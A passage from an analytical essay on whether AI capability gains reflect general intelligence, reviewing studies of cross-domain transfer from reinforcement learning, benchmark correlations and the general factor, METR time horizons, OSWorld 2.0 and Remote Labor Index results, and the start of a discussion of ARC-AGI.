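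This comparison is observational. Different teams built the models with different data and methods, so the training domain was not the only difference between them. The average gain of 9.49 points from code also comes mostly from one model. The three models changed by 30.12, 4.61 and −6.27 points. The first rose from 0.5% to 76.8% on a set of basic programming problems and from 11.4% to 80.1% on school mathematics. Its developers started from a model built for programming, which presumably could already solve basic problems but did not give its answers in a form the test accepted.

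Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems each from mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. The large gains disappeared:

- The mathematics copy gained about 3 points on mathematics and improved on most of the coding tests. But it got worse at the knowledge tasks, and its average over everything outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points.
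- The code copy had mixed results in mathematics. Its score on the school problems fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. It also got worse at the knowledge tasks.
- The knowledge copy improved slightly at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge tasks themselves. Medicine, law and finance may have too little in common to count as one domain.

To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues tried to measure how far apart the domains are. They had one language model solve 1,470 sample tasks and another label each step of the solutions as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each domain using a statistic that is zero when two mixes are identical. Mathematics and code were 0.18 apart, mathematics and knowledge tasks 0.29, and code and knowledge tasks 0.69. This fits the finding that mathematics helped code but not medicine or law. But the distance between two domains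 is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why knowledge training helped mathematics while mathematics training did the opposite.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found wider transfer from mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the model's score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test, from 37.6% to 40.2% on medical questions, and from 69.2% to 70.0% on a test of following instructions.

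Huan and colleagues trained another copy on the same problems by having it imitate solutions written by a larger model. It scored 85.0% on MATH500, close to the first copy's 87.8%, but its programming score fell to 21.9% and its score for following instructions to 42.3%. Two models can therefore be about equally good at mathematics while one has improved in other domains and the other has got worse. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other domains, and the ones that had were mainly trained by reinforcement learning.

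### Gains that come from answering in the right form

Software grades most of these tests, and it usually gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. A base model, which has only been pretrained, often continues the prompt instead of answering it, or never clearly states a final answer. Almost any further training can fix this. The model's scores then rise in every domain, even if it can't solve any new problems.

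Yang and colleagues reported that training a model on mathematics or logic improved its science scores. They measured science with GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, on which guessing would score about 25%. The base model scored around 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6% and training on logic raised it to 21.5%, both still worse than guessing. These gains give little reason to think that the model learned any science, because it could have made them by giving usable answers more often.

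In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and puzzles. They used the base version and the Instruct version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score and lowered the average coding score in both versions, whichever set of mathematics problems they used.

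On zebra puzzles, the base version scored 0.27% before training and between 18% and 31% after training on mathematics, code or knights-and-knaves puzzles. The Instruct version started at 31.5%, and training on mathematics lowered its score. This suggests that the base version mostly learned to format its answers correctly. Formatting doesn't explain every gain, though, because training on one set of mathematics problems also raised the Instruct version's score on knights-and-knaves puzzles from 10% to 25%.

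Losses can have the same cause. Li and colleagues trained both versions on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The base version's coding average fell from 67% to 30%, but the Instruct version's fell only from 73% to 71%. Training on a number game is unlikely to have erased half of one model's programming knowledge and almost none of the other's. In another test, the researchers changed only the template, the fixed wording placed around each question, and the same trained model scored 3%, 52% or 64% on a set of programming problems. Few of the transfer effects in these studies are as large as the differences between those scores.

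The most positive results come from *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a library of programs that generate more than 100 kinds of task. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on a single category of task, and reported 16 results on categories other than the one trained on, of which 13 were gains. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as carrying out a search procedure, raised algebra scores by 29.1 points and geometry scores by 22.3.

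Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points, although the model did poorly at the games themselves, so it must have learned something other than how to play. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that it learned to satisfy several constraints at once. It may instead have learned to format its answers correctly, because the training also rewarded correct formatting and the test tasks came from the same library as the training tasks.

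Gains were smaller on tests from outside the library. After training on the library's mathematics tasks, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on an established mathematics benchmark, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. Both gained half a point on school mathematics. If skills carried over as widely as the algebra results suggest, these gains should have been larger, since the training and the tests were both in mathematics.

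### Shopping, household tasks and using a computer

All of these tests involve answering a question. Web navigation also requires a series of actions, which fewer experiments cover. In the most relevant experiment, from *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid.

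Training raised the model's success rate by 20 to 61 percentage points in the environment where it trained. But in 16 of the 18 tests in other environments, the model did worse than it had before training. Training on shopping tasks, for example, raised its success rate on those tasks by 23.6 points but lowered its success rate on household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%.

Similar subject matter didn't prevent these losses. The household and laboratory tasks both involve finding objects and using them in the right order, yet training on the household tasks reduced performance on the laboratory tasks more than training on Sokoban did. Liu and colleagues suggest that training transfers better from environments that show the model more information and require longer plans. They call the evidence from four environments "indicative rather than conclusive".

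Researchers trained one copy of a model on ordinary shopping tasks, and its success rate on household tasks fell from 21.9% to 17.0%. When they added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, which forced it to pick out what mattered, the rate rose to 25.8% instead. Practice at shopping could therefore improve performance on household tasks, but in this test it did so only when the training included distractions.

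Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, report more positive results. They gave models a simple virtual computer where they could run commands, write files and install software. Without any training, this raised one model's mathematics score from 26.0% to 41.5%, a gain that came from the harness rather than from transfer between domains. A weaker model's score fell from 46.0% to 32.5% with the computer.

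Cheng, Huang and colleagues then trained models on general reading tasks, placing the background material in files so that the models had to search for it. None of the tasks was about programming. They report that the trained models improved in every domain tested, including software engineering, and that they improved even without a computer to use. Some of this is near transfer, since software engineering also involves searching files and running commands. The improvement without a computer is more interesting, because the models could only have carried over habits such as breaking up a problem and checking their work.

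Neither experiment had a model operate real websites by looking at a screen, so they don't show how much of the rise in scores on tests such as OSWorld came from training on other kinds of tasks.

The table below brings the controlled results together. Numbers are changes in percentage points from the model's score before training.

| Study | Model | Practised | Improved elsewhere | Barely changed or got worse |
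|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | Most coding tests | Knowledge tasks (worse) |
| Hu and colleagues | Same | Code | Some mathematics tests | School mathematics −4.7; knowledge tasks (worse) |
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Each of six domains | Mathematics, code, science | Logic, simulation, tables |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Mathematics | Puzzles +13.4 | Code −3.2 |
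| Li and colleagues | Same | Code | Puzzles +13.5 | Mathematics −3.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Same | Puzzles | Mathematics +7.0; code +3.9 | – |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Algorithms | Algebra +29.1; geometry +22.3 | – |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Same | Games | Algebra +21.8 | Abstract grid puzzles −2.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | Science +9.0; logic +9.0 | Puzzles +3.8 |
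| Yang and colleagues | Same | Science | Mathematics +20.8 | Logic +3.6; puzzles +2.3 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Code +10.9; medical questions +2.6 | Following instructions +0.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Online shopping | – | Household tasks −15.0; Sokoban +0.3 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Several | Reading tasks on a virtual computer | All tested domains | – |

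### Order and mixture

Developers of commercial models train them on several domains, and the order can matter as much as the choice of domains. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. When they reversed the order, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. Training on science alone had given a science score of 38%, so the later training on mathematics had undone much of the model's gain in science.

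Training on several domains together avoids some of these losses. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on a mixture usually matched or beat training on the test domain alone. Li and colleagues got their best overall average by combining mathematics, code and puzzles, although the model did worse on puzzles than when it trained only on them. So the losses are probably smaller in a commercial model than in single-domain experiments.

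### Teaching a skill or drawing one out

Training in almost any domain improves performance in mathematics, while performance on zebra puzzles improves mainly through practice on those puzzles. Yang and colleagues and Cheng, Hao and colleagues both suspect that pretraining explains the difference, because the base models' training data probably included a great deal of mathematics and very few logic puzzles of this kind. On this view, reinforcement learning makes the model use mathematics it has already learned, and practice in many other domains can have the same effect.

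Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will look incapable on a test that allows one attempt, but it has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 50%, the one-attempt test will seem to show a new skill, even though the model's pass@64 before training would show that it could already solve the problem occasionally.

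According to Cheng, Hao and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem, and concluded that reinforcement learning adds no fundamentally new reasoning ability. Cheng, Hao and colleagues describe other findings that support this conclusion. Some models improved at mathematics after training on a single example, or with rewards that were random or deliberately wrong. Wrong rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the models must already have had the knowledge. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others.

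Cheng, Hao and colleagues repeated the pass@k test with their own models. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the larger one did not catch up in the range they tested. On zebra puzzles, both trained models stayed ahead of their base models, which suggests that training had taught them something new. The researchers also cite work in which much longer reinforcement learning produced strategies that the base model never found, even with a very large number of attempts.

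Pass@k is an imperfect measure because it changes with the settings that control how varied a model's attempts are, and because a model given many attempts can reach a correct final answer by luck. Cheng, Hao and colleagues themselves advise treating pass@k as one indicator among several.

Even so, their results suggest a problem for the claim that these gains show progress toward AGI. The models showed the clearest signs of new skill in zebra puzzles, which they had practised. Transfer was strongest in mathematics, where the base model seems to have had much of the skill already. If this holds generally, reinforcement learning teaches models new skills in the tasks they practise, but elsewhere it mostly draws out skills they gained in pretraining.

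If this is true of Mythos Preview, practice at programming made the model more reliable at using what it had read about security. Such a gain would be poor evidence that the model could become skilled in a field with little published text.

Someone who accepts Agüera y Arcas's view of language training could reply that this puts the generality in pretraining, where he had already located it. A model that contains usable knowledge of hundreds of fields, and needs only a little practice in one of them to apply it in others, is general in an important sense. This reply is reasonable for fields that people have written about at length, but weaker for knowledge that nobody has written down.

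### Limits of the evidence

The largest model in the controlled single-domain experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. Larger models might transfer more. Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw very similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which is mild evidence against this, but both sizes are small by the standards of leading laboratories. The training was also short. For example, most of Liu and colleagues' training runs lasted 150 steps.

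Nor do these experiments test Mechanize's prediction about practice in thousands of varied environments. Six domains are too few for that.

Almost all the models belong to the Qwen family or derive from it. Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so the explanation based on that data remains a guess. Conclusions may also change with the base model. When Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with a Llama model, its average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, whereas the original model's had fallen by 1.8.

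Large gains across domains come mostly from base models, which had the most to learn about answering questions. Models that had already been through later training usually gained less or got worse, although Reasoning Gym is an exception. Commercial developers add new training to models that already follow instructions well, so the smaller effects are probably more typical of commercial models.

### Transfer in people

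Weak transfer between domains would count against AI only if people transferred skills better, and a century of research suggests that they often don't. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the belief that training one mental ability strengthens others. In one experiment, people practised judging the areas of rectangles and then judged the areas of other shapes and sizes. Their improvement carried over only in part, even though the tasks were similar. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share particular elements.

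Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many studies on whether learning chess or music, or training working memory, improves people's reasoning or school results. Some studies reported benefits, but these shrank to almost nothing in the better-designed studies, which compared the trained group with people doing another engaging activity. Training did improve people's performance on tasks similar to the one they had practised.

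A model that trains on mathematics without getting better at law is much like a person in that respect. If people count as generally intelligent, general intelligence can't require far transfer from narrow practice. This weakens the fourth step of the argument for progress toward AGI, that AGI requires this kind of transfer. For the same reason, critics can't treat the empty cells in these tables as proof that the models lack generality.

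Critics reasonably reply that people don't need such transfer because they can learn the next skill directly. A chess player who takes up law starts as a beginner but can become competent from some textbooks, a few teachers and a modest number of cases. Training on 40,000 mathematics problems raised the mathematics score of Hu and colleagues' model by about 3 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model had already learned a lot of mathematics and had less room to improve, while the chess player has years of schooling to draw on. But it suggests that the more important difference between people and models is how much practice they need to learn something new.

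People also rarely lose one skill by practising another, whereas Liu and colleagues' model became half as good at housework after training on online shopping. Mixed training and better-designed environments can reduce such losses, but they require the developer to foresee which skills the model will need to keep.

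## Whether abilities rise together across models

Outsiders can't run single-domain training experiments on a commercial model, but they can look at its test scores. Models that are better at programming also tend to be better at mathematics, science questions and most other things people test. One explanation is that a single general ability accounts for all the scores and that newer models have more of it. If so, a gain in programming or security would usually indicate growing general ability.

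### The general factor in people and in models

The argument comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics, and tested how well the children could tell musical pitches apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others. Spearman concluded that a general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on every test, alongside abilities specific to each test.

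To look for a general factor in AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then use a method such as principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. Suppose many models take three tests, and the scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.7. Once the scores are on a common scale, the best weighted sum gives the three tests equal weight and accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or 80%, of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, no weighted sum could account for more than a third.

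Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, treating each model like a person taking a set of intelligence tests. He points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities. Most definitions of AGI instead concern the number of abilities. A system that could do thousands of tasks could meet such a definition even if its skill at each were unrelated to its skill at the others.

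The first studies of language models disagreed about how many factors underlie their abilities. *ADELE technical blog* reports that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can reveal the structure of intelligence only if the tests cover most of its aspects. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one. The models in those studies are long out of date, but choosing the right tests is still a problem.

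### Epoch AI's general dimension

Epoch AI has compared the rankings of models on about 15 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as another coding test would.

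In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported a principal component analysis of a larger set of scores, in which the first component accounted for about half the variation. The weights Epoch AI lists for this component are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest level of FrontierMath, so it looks like general capability.

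Most models had scores on only some of the tests. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models, assuming that models with similar scores on some tests would have similar scores on the rest. This may have made the general dimension look somewhat stronger than it is.

The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data. It gave positive weight to agentic tests, including OSWorld and another test of computer use, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which had the five highest scores on it. The five lowest-scoring models were all OpenAI's.

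The second component must have some negative weights because the method makes it independent of the first, which has only positive weights. The negative weights therefore don't mean that Claude models got worse at mathematics. But which tests received them shows that Claude models were better at using computers than their general level would predict, and worse at advanced mathematics. So even in data with a strong general dimension, reasoning and web navigation, two of the abilities in the AGI claim, varied somewhat independently.

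Epoch AI also combines test scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that took more than one. A simple average wouldn't work because old tests become too easy for new models, and few models have taken every test. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 30% on a new one, while model B takes only the new test and scores 60%. A's scores show that the new test is harder, and B did better on it, so B gets the higher index.

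The ECI assumes that a single scale is enough, so a rising index can't prove that one general ability exists. Better evidence is that the index predicts scores on individual tests well, although its correlation with its component benchmarks ranges from 0.46 to 0.96. The size of an increase is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the distances between values on the index depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. A ten-point rise at the top of the scale may not be the same improvement as a ten-point rise lower down.

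Release dates are a bigger problem. Among children aged three to sixteen, the taller ones know more words, but only because they are older. Likewise, almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly for this reason, and that benchmarks covering only recent models might rank them differently.

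Recent results suggest that different models lead on different kinds of task. If one ability determined the results, the same few models should lead on nearly every test. In October 2026, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard page that also summarises other benchmarks, listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra among the top three on most of its programming tests. The top three were Grok 4.6, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.7 on its finance test, and Grok 4.7, GLM 5.3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra on insurance underwriting. Gemini 4 Argon led on legal work. The page gives only the top three for each test, however, and Opus 5.5 and Astra may not have taken all of the tests.

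### Correlation without transfer

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that training in one domain improves another. Suppose a developer trains three models separately in coding, mathematics and web tasks. Each unit of training adds 20 points in its own domain and none in the others.

| Model | Units of training in each domain | Coding | Mathematics | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
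| B | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The scores in any two domains have a correlation of 1, and a single component accounts for all the variation. But there was no transfer between domains, and the scores rose together only because the developer spent equally on all three.

People's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, but practice at chess or music does little for their school results. So psychologists can't infer from these correlations, which they summarize as a general factor, that practising one skill improves others. They have never agreed on what causes the correlations. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general ability if each test drew on a different mix of many small, independent abilities. His account resembles the shared-skills explanation for why models improve at tasks they weren't trained on.

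Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though it accepts that such training might still generalise well.

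A third possibility is that larger models with more pretraining improve at nearly everything, as Sutskever believes, even if practice at coding does little for mathematics. The general factor would then reflect a real, broad improvement that came from scale. Security skills could improve as part of this, without any transfer from programming.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how much each model trained in each domain, and have some models that were trained unevenly. Suppose the developer in the example adds a fourth model, with three units of training in coding and one each in mathematics and web tasks. With no transfer, it would score 60 in coding and 20 in each of the other two. If it scores 35 in mathematics, the extra 15 points came from its coding training. To rule out scale as the cause, the models would also need the same size and pretraining. Developers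 could make this comparison, but they don't publish the figures outsiders would need.

Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill follow the general dimension, which doesn't require those figures. In the example, the three models would all do equally badly on a skill the developer hadn't trained. If real models' scores on such a benchmark rose with their general capability, parallel training would be a poor explanation, but the result wouldn't show whether scale or transfer was responsible. It is also hard to know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

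The answer also affects forecasts. In the contingent world, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Models could still gain a very broad range of skills, but only while developers could afford to keep adding them one by one.

### Time horizons in different domains

Correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show how far each ability is from the human level. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides one way to compare abilities on a human scale. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

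METR first measured time horizons mostly on software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurements to nine benchmarks, using published scores and measured or estimated times for people to complete the tasks. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer or website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could handle programming tasks that take people 100 minutes could therefore handle website or desktop tasks that take them only one to two and a half minutes.

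Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others but were about two years behind. This pattern could reflect a general ability that reaches some domains later than others, or separate investment in each domain that started later for computer use. Self-driving horizons grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. A difference that large is hard to explain if one ability is responsible for progress in every domain, although Tesla's driving system is a different kind of AI from a language model.

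Poor tools may explain part of the lag in computer use. OSWorld found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures, and a model that understands a task will still fail if it misses the button. But METR notes that inaccurate clicks might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's structure as text.

The estimate for computer use was rough because METR had only an overall score for OSWorld and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For most benchmarks, it had individual results or separate scores for easy and hard tasks. METR (2026) repeated the figure of 40 to 100 times in January, citing the 2025 comparison. As of August 2026, METR still expected horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

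Horizons also depend heavily on the success rate chosen. METR assumes that the odds of failure rise by a fixed factor each time a task's length doubles, and on its software and research tasks that factor averaged about 1.8. Raising the odds of success from 1:1 (a 50% success rate) to 4:1 (80%) therefore requires halving the task's length about 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. A typical model with a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about an hour.

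The same formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or a minute and a half for that model. But METR says nobody can estimate a 99% horizon from existing benchmarks, because that would require about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. The 80% figure isn't independent evidence, because METR fits a single curve to all the results. Better performance on very hard tasks can therefore lower a model's estimated 80% horizon even if it does no worse on easier ones. The gap between the 50% horizon and the higher-reliability horizons still matters in practice, because some work is worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

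### Ten abilities from human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of cognitive skill of a well-educated adult. Its measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of human test results. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. The paper adapts it into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scored all 100 points would be AGI.

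| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved between the two models, which fits the idea that a general ability was improving. The gain in reasoning is the most relevant because this category uses new problems that a system can't solve from learned habits alone. But some of the gains have more ordinary explanations. For example, a developer can raise the hearing score by building a model that accepts sound.

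Three abilities didn't improve. One was long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, which stayed at zero. Patel misses this ability when he can't teach a model to choose better clips. Another was memory retrieval, which includes not making things up. It stayed at 4 out of 10, although general knowledge was nearly perfect.

These scores are from 2025, so they don't describe models such as Mythos Preview or Astra. They also depend on how much weight each ability gets. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten equally to emphasise breadth, so speed counts as much as reasoning. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. Someone who thinks that learning on the job is central to intelligence could reasonably prefer those weights.

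Adding up the points also lets a strength in one area make up for a missing ability in another. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it would still have to start afresh with every new user. If the ten scores were multiplied instead, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, so a system that lacks an ability can't qualify. But the total is still a poor measure of the distance left, because the last ten points may be much harder to gain than the previous ten.

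### Finishing long tasks on a computer

The original OSWorld no longer distinguishes the best models well. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on its corrected version, but a typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces these with 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks use desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, including a bank and an email service.

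In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim through an old reimbursement site. It follows instructions in a PDF, works out the right amount from messy receipts, and finds missing employee details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes what it has to do. It must also notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve and ask about it.

Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, full completion means passing every checkpoint in a task, while the partial score is the average fraction passed. The table gives the best listed result for five of the models on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a research partner on the project.

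| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The leaderboard has a second entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.4% completed in full and a partial score of 68.3%, and no explanation for the difference. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

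It can be hard to tell from a company's announcement whether a score is the share of tasks a model finished or a partial score. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, but according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks such results, this is a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Steel.dev also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% completed in full and 77.9% partial, but Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading, so this result isn't directly comparable with the table either.

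*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to losing track of the task as a whole. Agents could usually click the right button or write the necessary code, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. This counts against the claim that training in programming teaches models to monitor their own work in all kinds of tasks, because the tested agents were good programmers. But the highest rate of fully completed tasks has since more than doubled, so the weakness may not last.

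The newer results also make METR's 2025 comparison out of date. A model that finishes 44% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours has a computer-use horizon far above a couple of minutes. Software horizons have grown too, so computer use may still be behind software, but these scores don't show by how much.

### Paid freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a wider range of work, with 240 projects that freelancers had completed in areas including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

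The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index appeared. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center had also improved the harness by adding a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project and the other two models $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

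These results are much lower than the same models' scores on programming tests, and they are uneven in a way that time horizons can't describe. Models did no worse on projects that took people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. METR's method relies on longer tasks being harder, which is roughly true of programming but not of this wider range of work.

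One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why human evaluators are still necessary. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model it built was malformed. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order.

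The index leaves out physical work and jobs that involve direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that a model could take over a whole profession.

Epoch AI has tested this by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the requirements. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers a later round with newer models, Hong (2026) found that none of the six she tested, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

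### Uneven abilities and a general factor

A jagged profile is compatible with a strong general factor. The factor reflects whether models that are better at one task are also better at others, while the profile shows how good one model is at each task compared with people. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in programming and 10, 20 and 30 in computer use. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but every model scores 60 points lower in computer use than in programming.

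The theory of human intelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues use also separates reasoning, memory and speed, even though people's scores on them are correlated. So critics can't refute a general factor in models by finding a task that a model does badly even though it programs well. They would need to show that generally stronger models do no better at such tasks than weaker ones.

But the general factor doesn't reflect abilities that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage. A test on which all models get the same score can't correlate with other tests, so it has no effect on the first component. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks for abilities just within reach of current models, because those benchmarks distinguish between them. The general dimension in Epoch AI's data is therefore general across the abilities models have started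 to show, which may be only some of the abilities people have.

A rise along the general dimension is real evidence of broader ability under definitions of AGI based on the range of tasks a system can do. It is much weaker evidence under Chollet's definition, because the scores don't show how much training each skill took. If a new model's security skill is far above what its general level would predict, as Claude models' computer use once was, Beren's suspicion that the skill was trained directly becomes more plausible.

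## Whether current systems can learn unfamiliar tasks

During training, a model may have learned every skill that a set of tests measures, so even a strong general factor doesn't show that the model can learn something new. The main attempt to measure learning apart from stored skill is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that Chollet began in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation he started with Mike Knoop, now runs the series.

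### The first two versions

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that a typical puzzle has three example pairs, every puzzle has its own rule, and the solver needs only ideas that children usually have by the age of four. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

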